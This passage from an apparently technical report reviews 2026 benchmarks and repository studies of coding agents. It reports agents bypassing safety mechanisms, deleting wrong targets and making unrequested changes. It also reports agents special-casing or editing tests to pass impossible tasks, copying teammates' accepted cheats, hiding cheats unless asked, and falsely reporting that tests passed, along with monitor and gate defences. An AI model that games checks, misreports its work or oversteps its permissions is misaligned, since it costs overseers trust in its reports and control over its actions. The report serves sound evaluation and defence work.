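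The researchers ran the benchmark's 500 scenarios about 7,500 times in total, in May 2026 or earlier, using 15 combinations of four products and six models. They recorded shell commands and the agents' built-in file operations, because many edits would not appear in a shell log. They then used fixed rules to judge each run.

To check the rules, two people relabeled 50 runs. The rules had caught every violation they found, but 6 of the 25 runs the rules flagged were false alarms. All six came from one category, which contains only 15 of the 500 scenarios and so can add at most 3 percentage points to any rate.

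A pilot test measured the effect of telling the agent what it may do. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had authorized. With Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, removing the statement raised the number of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0 of 76 to 13 of 76 (17.1%). If the statement made no difference, the chance of all 13 changes going the same way would be about 1 in 4,000. The share of such runs rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

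The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and the temptations. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Results were also unstable in a repeat of the pilot, where MiniMax-M2.7's overstepping rate without the statement was 6.6% in one version and 21.1% in the other. The pilot shows that stating the limits can matter a lot in some situations, but the typical benefit is probably far smaller than 17 points.

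The pilot also shows that if a test's prompt lists what the agent may do, the test measures whether the agent can follow a list. Users rarely provide such a list, so the results may overstate how well the agent behaves at work.

The share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action varied more between products than between models. The table shows this share for the three models that all four products ran.

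| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The three permissive products range from 5.4% to 27.7%, while OpenHands, which tends to ask the user before continuing, ranges from 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than any of the others, so it did not stay within its limits by doing less.

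The 27.7% figure is less certain than it looks because it may come from fewer runs than reported. Qu and colleagues give a sample of 500 runs, but they report only 14 critical violations and say that 8.8% of runs had at least one, which would be 44 of 500 runs. Both numbers fit a sample of about 160 runs. With that smaller sample, the true rate would probably still be above 20%, far higher than for OpenHands.

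The reason for the gap is also unclear. Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands's practice of asking first, but they had switched off its confirmation setting for the experiment, so a formal approval step can't explain the gap. OpenHands's standing instructions or tools might explain it. The comparison is good evidence that the software around a model affects how far the model oversteps, but it doesn't show which part of that software to copy.

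The permissive products' violations fell into a few categories. In a repeat of the benchmark, Claude Code weakened or bypassed a safety mechanism in 36.7% of the scenarios designed to tempt it to, Gemini CLI in 35.3% and Codex in 25.6%, compared with 3.3% for OpenHands. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed configuration without being asked in more than 40% of the configuration scenarios. Misuse of Git was rarer, at 14.0% for Gemini CLI and under 7% for the others. These results somewhat support protecting checks and configuration files first, although each percentage depends on how tempting the researchers made the scenarios.

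### Requests that don't identify their target

A careful agent could work out most of what the user wanted in the tidying example, but some requests don't contain enough information for that. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench in response to cases such as the PocketOS incident, in which an agent working on a staging task reportedly deleted a production database. (Ji also led the independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode.) *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes the July 2026 benchmark, which covers development and operations work such as deleting old branches, changing test settings and rolling back releases.

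It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behavior of a tool. Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. The wording varies along three axes:

- **Intent clarity** has four levels. The clearest names the action, and vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is live.
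- **Target certainty** also has four levels. The clearest names one object exactly, and the vaguest could refer to several.
- **Blast radius** has two levels. The request places the action either somewhere contained or somewhere shared, where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all.

One family involves deleting an expired build artifact. Suppose the online shop's storage holds build 112, which the team keeps for rollbacks, build 114, which has expired, and build 115, which is live. The clearest request would be "delete expired build 114 from the test storage". Making only the intent vaguer might give "build 114 in the test storage needs dealing with". Making only the target vaguer might give "delete the old build from the test storage", which could mean 112 or 114. In the version with a larger blast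 radius, build 114 would be in storage shared with production.

A program compares the storage before and after the run. If the agent deletes only build 114, the run is a safe success. If it deletes build 112, it has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes everything older than build 115, it has deleted the right build but exceeded its scope. If it asks which build the user means, it has not acted, so the run counts as neither a success nor a violation.

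The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, all with confirmation turned off.

| Agent and model | Acted | Violated a boundary (all runs) | Violated a boundary (runs in which it acted) | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
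| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% is a percentage of only the runs in which the agent acted, although the abstract describes it as a share of runs. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the request named the target exactly to 8.6% at the vaguest level, while actions on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent had a weaker effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what to do with a clear target, but even a capable agent can only guess or ask when the target itself is unclear.

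Agents acted about as often when the blast radius was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). In the earlier cost example, asking a person becomes worthwhile when the potential loss is large enough. These agents apparently didn't adjust for the size of the loss, so a team should not rely on an agent to become more careful near production. However, the experiment changed only the wording, and a real production system might give the agent stronger signals.

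The results also help explain why OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts behind Dhuri's gate. Dhuri couldn't tell whether the agent harness or the model was responsible. In UnderSpecBench, OpenCode acted in 83.0% of runs with DeepSeek-v4 but in 47.7% with Haiku 4.5, which suggests the model was responsible. The harness also affects behavior, since Codex-5.1-mini asked the user three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking easier, for example by offering it as a tool, but they did not test this.

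### Quality gates and release control

Two of UnderSpecBench's nine areas, quality gates and releases, concern the pipeline. The quality-gate tasks include adding a commit hook, changing when tests rerun and excluding a folder of generated code from a scan. The release tasks include disabling an experimental workflow, lifting a release freeze in development and marking a service as ready.

Agents exceeded their scope in 16.0% of runs on the release tasks. Across the seven areas outside live operations, which include quality gates, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. It was much higher in the two areas that deal with live systems, at 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent has to act on. Deleting one artifact affects one object, while changing a traffic rule or an alert often affects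 every service that shares it.

The rates measure how often agents exceed their scope, not how much harm results, so release control can be riskier than its fairly low rate suggests. Several of these tasks use control-plane authority, and an error rate of 16% is too high for them because one mistake, such as disabling the wrong workflow, can affect every later change.

A gate can't determine which build the user meant by "the old one", but it can block a deletion unless the user's authorization names the build, which forces the agent to ask. For routine work, it is easier for the user to name the target in the request.

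### Why the rates are so far apart

Dhuri's agents tried to cross a boundary in about 6% of steps behind the gate, which is compatible with the UnderSpecBench result, where agents violated a boundary in more than half of the runs in which they acted.

Dhuri set clear boundaries. The service refused the request, the documentation said "do not use", and the agent could always stop and report the problem. When the service refused, agents stopped and reported it in 44 of 45 runs. Most of UnderSpecBench doesn't mark the boundary, and the vaguest requests omit the one fact the agent needs to find it. Only one of the 32 versions of each task is fully explicit, so the overall rate largely reflects how many vague prompts the researchers chose to include. A team whose requests always name their targets should expect a rate closer to the 9.6% for wrong targets. Even at that level, agents exceeded the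 scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

The denominators also differ. Dhuri divided by all steps behind the gate, including those in which the agent gave up. The headline rate in UnderSpecBench excludes every run in which the agent asked, refused or stopped. For Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the rate is 27.0% of all runs, but 55.8% (27.0/48.4) of the runs in which the agent acted. The smaller figure is better for estimating how much damage a batch of requests might cause, while the larger is better for judging how far to trust an action the agent has decided to take.

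The studies also counted different things. At each boundary behind the gate, Dhuri looked for one kind of forbidden request, while UnderSpecBench counts any change to the wrong object and any unnecessarily broad action. The studies also used different models. Dhuri ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, both much stronger than Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. Newer models may handle vague requests better, but no study here tested the same requests on both generations.

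Dhuri's experiment suggests that clear boundaries matter even for one agent. OpenCode used a found token in nine of ten runs when no rule forbade it, but tried to in only one of five when a rule did.

### Overstepping in routine coding work

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller violations in everyday programming. The October 2026 benchmark has about 7,400 tasks from 115 real repositories, in which agents write a missing function, move or delete files, or run and test existing code. The researchers ran a sample of 1,000 tasks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and on three open-source agent frameworks (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model.

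The table gives the lowest and highest rates among these ten combinations.

| Violation | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left invalid syntax | 0–58.5% | 0–20.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Changed surrounding code it should have preserved | 0.2–21.5% | 3.5–17.5% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed a function's name or inputs | 0–3.3% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Changed supplied code or its documentation | 2.2–59.3% | 3.5–38.0% | 0–3.5% |
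| Created an unrequested file | 0–10.3% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79.0% |
| Read too few or too many files | 21.7–33.3% | 18.5–67.5% | 51.0–98.5% |
| Modified an unrelated file | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed the environment unnecessarily | 0–10.0% | 1.0–15.5% | 0.5–53.0% |
| Used excessive computing resources | 0–35.2% | 0–14.5% | 0–19.0% |
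| Failed to do the task | 1.0–70.8% | 2.0–90.0% | 0.5–98.0% |

These rates are high partly because the definitions are strict. Reading one extra file or rewording a function's documentation counts as a violation. Invalid syntax and unfinished tasks reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of restraint. The rows on modifying or deleting files and changing the environment are closest to the restrictions in this report.

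The deletion tasks give a cleaner test of the earlier explanation. In one task, the request gives the path of the file to delete, and none of the nine combinations with published figures deleted anything else. In another, the agent has to find and delete a file that doesn't belong in a package. The same nine combinations deleted a file they should have kept in 10% to 92% of runs, and GPT-5 in smolagents had the highest rate.

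This second task is not truly ambiguous. An agent could identify the misplaced file by reading the package carefully, since the file depends on code that isn't there. Agents could therefore have avoided most of the mistakes without asking the user, whereas in UnderSpecBench asking would settle an unclear target.

The figures for changes to the environment, such as installing unneeded packages, are weaker evidence. A language model judged them, and on a sample of 200 runs it agreed with human labels 92.5% of the time. But violations were rare in that sample, so a judge that almost never reported one would also agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

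κ = (P − C)/(1 − C).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was −0.01, because chance alone would produce about 92.6% agreement. The judge may still work where violations are common, but the sample doesn't establish that, so the 53.0% figure needs independent confirmation.

OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash had that highest rate, although OpenHands stayed within scope most often in OverEager-Bench. Its advantage there may therefore not carry over to other tasks and models. Do and colleagues trace some of its violations to a file tool that both reads and writes, so the agent could change files even when the task only required reading them.

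### Written rules, better tools and hard limits

Do and colleagues also tested remedies, using smolagents and OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was a list of 12 written rules, such as limiting changes to what the task requires. Another was a set of five narrow tools, including one that replaces the body of a single function and can't touch the rest of the file. Their full system, Code-Kit, uses a second model to choose only the rules and tools that suit the task. The table averages the rates for all 11 violations.

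| Remedy | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Narrow tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Code-Kit | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The written rules made almost no difference on average, but the narrow tools helped somewhat. Code-Kit cut the average by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and agents also completed more tasks. With the Qwen model, the reductions were 12% and 32%.

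The average gives equal weight to reading an extra file and deleting one. In smolagents, about 43% of the improvement came from better choices about which files to read. One of the new tools lists the files a given file depends on, which is close to the list the judge uses for scoring. Unnecessary changes to the environment rose from 6.5% to 7.4%. The 52% figure therefore overstates the safety benefit, though unrequested file creation fell from 6.7% to 0.3%.

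The researchers also tried hard limits with Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy. For each type of task, they wrote a policy listing the files the agent could create, change or delete. They did not report rates for those three violations because the policies were meant to prevent them. The share of failed tasks fell from 32.1% to 29.0% in smolagents and from 40.1% to 30.1% in OpenHands. By contrast, FORGE's policies had sharply reduced the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers had fitted the Progent policies closely to each type of task, so the policies rarely blocked anything the agent needed. A team would have to write similar policies for its own tasks. The policies also still allowed unwanted edits inside permitted files.

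Code-Kit gives agents narrow tools for changing files but doesn't enforce limits on changes made with other tools. In OpenHands, agents using Code-Kit still modified unrelated files in 10.1% of runs because the ordinary file editor and the shell remained available. To turn these limits into invariants, the harness has to apply the same permissions to every tool that can change a file.

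## Experiments on passing a check without meeting its purpose

An agent can stay within its permissions and still defeat the purpose of a gate. A merge gate that requires passing tests guarantees that the merged revision passed those tests, but not that the code is correct, because the tests cover only a few of the inputs that customers will supply.

Suppose the online shop must charge 8% tax on everything except food, and three tests check the function that calculates the tax. The table shows two faulty versions of the function. One stores the three expected answers and returns zero for any other basket. The other charges 8% on everything, including food.

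| Basket | Tested? | Correct tax | Stored answers | 8% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 shirt | Yes | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| $25 lamp | Yes | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $100 coat | Yes | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| $50 jacket | No | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| $20 of food | No | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.60 |

Both versions pass all three tests, so the gate would let either merge. The safety invariant would also hold, because the record would show a genuine pass for that exact revision. The version with stored answers would fail a test for the jacket, but an agent that can see the new test could store a fourth answer. For any finite list of tests, some function passes them all and gives wrong answers for other inputs.

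An agent might charge tax on food in good faith because it overlooked the exemption. But storing the expected answers, a form of special-casing, makes sense only as a way to pass the tests. An agent that can edit the tests can also change an expected answer or delete a failing test. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

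### Tests that no honest solution can pass

On an ordinary task, someone has to judge whether the agent earned its pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the written specification. In a "one-off" task, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might expect $9 of tax on a coat when the specification gives $8. In a "conflicting" task, the tests expect both $8 and $9 for the same coat. The instructions give the specification priority, so an honest agent fails the tests or reports the problem, and any pass means the agent cheated.

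The benchmark has 103 single-function problems and 349 tasks from real repositories, each in both versions. Two studies from November 2026 reused the single-function problems with newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three Claude models, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In every row of the table, the agent could see the tests.

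| Study | Model | Task | Could the agent edit the tests? | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Repository, one-off | Yes | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Repository, conflicting | Yes | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repository, conflicting | Yes | 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3 | Repository, conflicting | Yes | 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Single function, one-off | No | 2.9% |
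| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single function, one-off | Yes | 43% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | Single function, one-off | Yes | 5.6% |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Single function, one-off | Yes | 3.3% |
| Vaid | GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | Single function, one-off | Yes | 7% |

None of the three models Ghosh tested passed a conflicting task. Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much it cheats.

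The high rates on repository tasks all come from 2025 models, and neither 2026 study repeated those tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Neither finding is specifically about cheating on tests.

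The wording of the instructions can matter more than the model. On conflicting single-function tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Ghosh reran the same 60 one-off tasks with one sentence added to Sonnet 5.5's instructions. Cheats fell from 22 to 8 with a sentence about an AI reviewer, to 6 with just "This session is recorded", and to 1 with a ban on special-casing. Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

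On repository tasks, however, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A clear instruction is easy to add and worth including, but the evidence that it can nearly eliminate cheating comes from small problems.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents often work in teams and read each other's code. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. In the team experiments, an agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record usually labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" if it didn't. The instructions forbade special-casing and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

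In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap probably comes from the problems themselves, because teammates worked on the same problem, and one that tempts the first agent to cheat is likely to tempt the next. Another experiment gave a cleaner comparison by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 44% of runs with none in the record and in 96% with one. A single accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

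Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With no teammate's code to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Any agent that knows a merge requires passing tests has much the same information, so a gate may make cheating more likely.

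Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but did not prevent it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code (34%) also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Cheating remained well above the rate for agents working alone.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. But agents can also learn how to cheat from the record. Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so the cheat is the only working example they have. That would explain why many agents copy even rejected code. If this explanation is right, removing rejected code from the record should work better than labeling it, though Vaid did not test this.

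Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Starting each task in a new session is therefore an easy precaution.

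About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, and every problem contained a faulty test. The ranking of models may not carry over to other settings either. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Ordinary tasks

Impossible tasks show what agents do when honest work cannot pass, a situation that is rarer in practice. In its benchmark of demanding but solvable coding tasks, Snorkel AI (2026) initially found signs of reward hacking in under 1% of trials.

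Tests can still give a misleading picture of ordinary work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. The researchers measure the gap

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower. This gap tended to grow with program size. In the most extreme case, Codex produced a C "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

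Deliberate exploits like this were rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so much of the gap probably reflects unfinished work rather than cheating. A merge gate that runs only the visible tests would accept both kinds of program.

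*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, reports on training with tasks drawn from real repositories. An automated review flagged 30.0% of one model's runs for fitting the code too closely to visible tests, 3.7% for tampering with tests and 8.3% for tampering with the software that runs them. Runs with test tampering passed less often than average (47.3% against 60.0%), perhaps because the model tampered mostly when it was already failing, or because the final evaluation ignored its edits.

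### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, because an agent can't easily fit its code to answers it hasn't seen. But agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. A team can compromise by showing the agent some tests and having the merge gate also run hidden ones.

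A few hidden tests will catch stored answers almost every time, but rare errors are harder to find. Suppose 1% of the shop's baskets contain food and the function is wrong only for those. Fifty hidden tests on randomly chosen baskets would all pass about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Someone who knows about the exemption could catch the error with one test on a basket that contains food.

Hidden tests also lose value with use. The agent learns something about them from each refused merge, and with enough attempts it could fit its code to them too. The team can limit attempts, keep failure messages brief and replace the tests from time to time, but brief messages make honest mistakes harder to fix. Models may also anticipate hidden tests. In reasoning that OpenAI published from an impossible coding task, a model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

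When Zhong and colleagues made tests read-only, agents could still run them, and success on ordinary tasks recovered. The researchers restored the original test files before scoring, and a pipeline can do the same before running a required check. Read-only tests helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.

Read-only tests prevent only some kinds of cheating, though. Some of the 2025 models left the tests alone and wrote code that interfered with the comparison between actual and expected answers. In Ghosh's study, agents could edit the tests, but all 55 cheats in the main runs relied on special cases in the code and left the test file unchanged at the end, so read-only tests would probably have prevented none of them. Some honest changes, such as the shop's switch from dollars to cents, also need new tests, and someone then has to approve the edit.

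### Independent test authors

If one agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex's code passed the tests Codex had written but sometimes failed most of the hidden ones. An agent can also write a test that replaces so much of the program with stand-ins, called mocks, that it hardly runs any of the real code.

A separate test author is less likely to make the same mistake, but can also miss cases. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. The compiler passed an established outside suite of more than 900 test programs, but failed about 17% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, which the outside suite didn't test because it contained only valid programs.

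Tests written for another purpose may also not match the request. The Qwen team found tests from real pull requests that checked something unrelated to the stated task or required the program to reproduce a typo. An independent author therefore needs to write tests from the specification, which takes time and works only if the specification is clear enough to test. None of these studies directly compares tests by independent authors with tests by the agent that wrote the code, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

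Adding visible tests is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

### A way to report that a task cannot be done

Agents may cheat partly because the harness gives them no other way to finish. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human intervention. On conflicting repository tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Agents solved slightly fewer ordinary tasks with it, and in practice someone would have to read the requests.

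Vaid's agents also had an exit, but most of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted ignored the exit and copied the cheat.

Another easy measure is to ask the agent what it did. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. A pipeline could request such a report before each merge and send any admission to a person. However, these agents had already passed when they were asked, and they might be less open if an admission could block the merge.

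A language model can also review the code for cheats. In Ghosh's study, one caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Repository tasks are harder to review, and the models that Zhong and colleagues used caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats in them. In one case, the reviewer accepted an agent's claim that it had kept the wrong behavior for compatibility with older code.

### Why no single verifier suffices

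*The Verification Horizon* offers a general explanation for why each remedy leaves something open. A verifier, meaning any test, model or person that judges the work, can only approximate what the user wants. A good one would be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit. The paper argues that most existing approaches manage two of the three:

- Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of the intent.
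- Language-model judges are cheap and can consider more of the intent, but a capable agent can learn to mislead them.
- Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

The list is a useful summary rather than a proof, and the team's own figures on test tampering suggest that tests are easier to exploit than it implies. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. Engineers can still prove that a particular program meets a precise specification, but the specification may leave out something the user wanted.

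The paper concludes that verifiers have to improve along with the agents they judge. For example, the team added a monitor that penalized suspicious shortcuts during training, such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts and to measure them, so any shortcut it missed counted as honest work. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new runs and adding the shortcuts it found. Vaid cites earlier research in which models trained against a monitor kept cheating and learned to conceal their intent.

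Most teams that use coding agents don't train them, so their agents aren't learning to exploit a particular gate. But choosing among many attempts can also favor those that exploit it. In the run that produced the table of stored answers, Codex had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A team that generates many candidate fixes should choose among them using tests the agent hasn't seen, and keep a further set for the merge gate.

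## What public repositories show

Several studies from 2026 use GitHub's public records to find out what happens to agents' changes in everyday work, where a repository's owners, rather than a researcher, decide whether a gate is in force. Most of the pull requests in these studies date from 2025, so the studies are a better guide to how people treat agents' work than to what current agents can do.

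### What the records contain

Researchers can find agents' work because many agents leave marks on it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the marks that appear in configuration files, commit authorship, branch names and labels. The paper's searches in October 2025 found about 2.7 million commits with the co-author address that Claude Code adds, and about 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch-name prefix. For each pull request, the public record usually shows the changed files, check results, comments, and the accounts that opened, reviewed and merged it. The workflow files that define the checks are public too.

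The markers that identify agent work are incomplete, and they change as the products change. At the startup studied in *Who Approved This?*, only 229 of the 657 pull requests associated with agents carried an explicit marker. A comparison group of "human" pull requests therefore probably includes some unmarked agent work, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

Outsiders looking at a public repository often can't see which checks a branch required on the day of a merge, who could bypass them, or whether an administrator had switched them off for a few minutes. They also can't see private code or what the person merging was thinking, but the missing server settings matter more for safety invariants.

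### Merges without a full set of passes

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied pull requests from Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. For their analysis of checks, they kept only merged pull requests in which the same developer had given the agent the task and merged the result. They compared "core" developers, roughly the top fifth by share of the project's past pull requests and reviews, with everyone else, whom they call "peripheral".

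| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 5,319 | 1,018 |
| All checks succeeded | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Scored as a failure | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No check ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Remainder, not explained | 17.8% | 21.1% |

The failure row represents about 1,060 merges by peripheral developers and 170 by core developers. In one of these merges, a developer asked Copilot to convert some interface tests in a Microsoft project. Copilot reported that all the tests passed when they didn't, and the developer twice replied that they were failing. After further attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing. The developer had followed the failures closely, so the decision to merge was probably deliberate.

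The 20.0% figure is hard to interpret, though. Under the study's stated rule, a pull request succeeds only if every check ends in "success", so a single skipped or neutral check makes it a failure. GitHub accepts both of those results for a required check. If the online shop's tests all pass and the pipeline skips a documentation job because no documentation changed, GitHub would allow the merge, but the study would count the pull request as a failure.

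The three categories don't add up to 100%, so the researchers did not apply that rule to every pull request. The unexplained remainder may include some skipped checks, in which case more of the 20.0% would be real failures. If the whole remainder consists of pull requests whose checks did not all succeed, the two groups are almost identical, at 37.8% and 37.6%. The difference between core and peripheral developers would then come entirely from pull requests with no checks.

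A pull request with no checks may belong to a project that has none. Some merges went to working branches, where teams often set looser requirements. In the study, 22% of peripheral developers' accepted pull requests and 14% of core developers' went to a branch other than the main one. The study shows that people often merged agents' work without a full set of passing checks, but it is weak evidence that less experienced developers are more careless.

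In the projects studied, failed checks made a merge less likely but, on average, did not block it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%. If a pull request with no failures has a 70% chance of merging, one failure would reduce that to about 66% and three to about 59%, while a strictly enforced gate would reduce it to zero. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes that people had closed without merging, and found that failing tests were the reason in 18.1% of cases and broken builds in another 2.1%.

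### Tests that replace the real code

Passing every test means little if the tests bypass the real code. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for mocks, which are stand-ins for real code, in 1.25 million commits from 2025 across 2,168 repositories.

Mocks are often sensible, since a test of the shop's checkout shouldn't charge a real credit card. But suppose the checkout gets its tax rate from another company's service, and the test uses a mock that always returns 8%. If that company changes its response format, the test will still pass while the real checkout fails.

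Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' and 26% of the others added mocks. (The paper's abstract presents the 36% as a share of all agents' commits, but the true share is about 8%.)

Part of this gap reflects which projects use agents. When Hora and Robbes compared commits within the same repository, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others in repositories with at least 50 agent commits. They measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta,

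δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

where X is a randomly chosen repository's share for agents and Y is one for other authors. Delta is 0 if neither tends to be larger and 1 if X is always larger. Here it was 0.25, which counts as a small effect. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, and delta was almost exactly zero.

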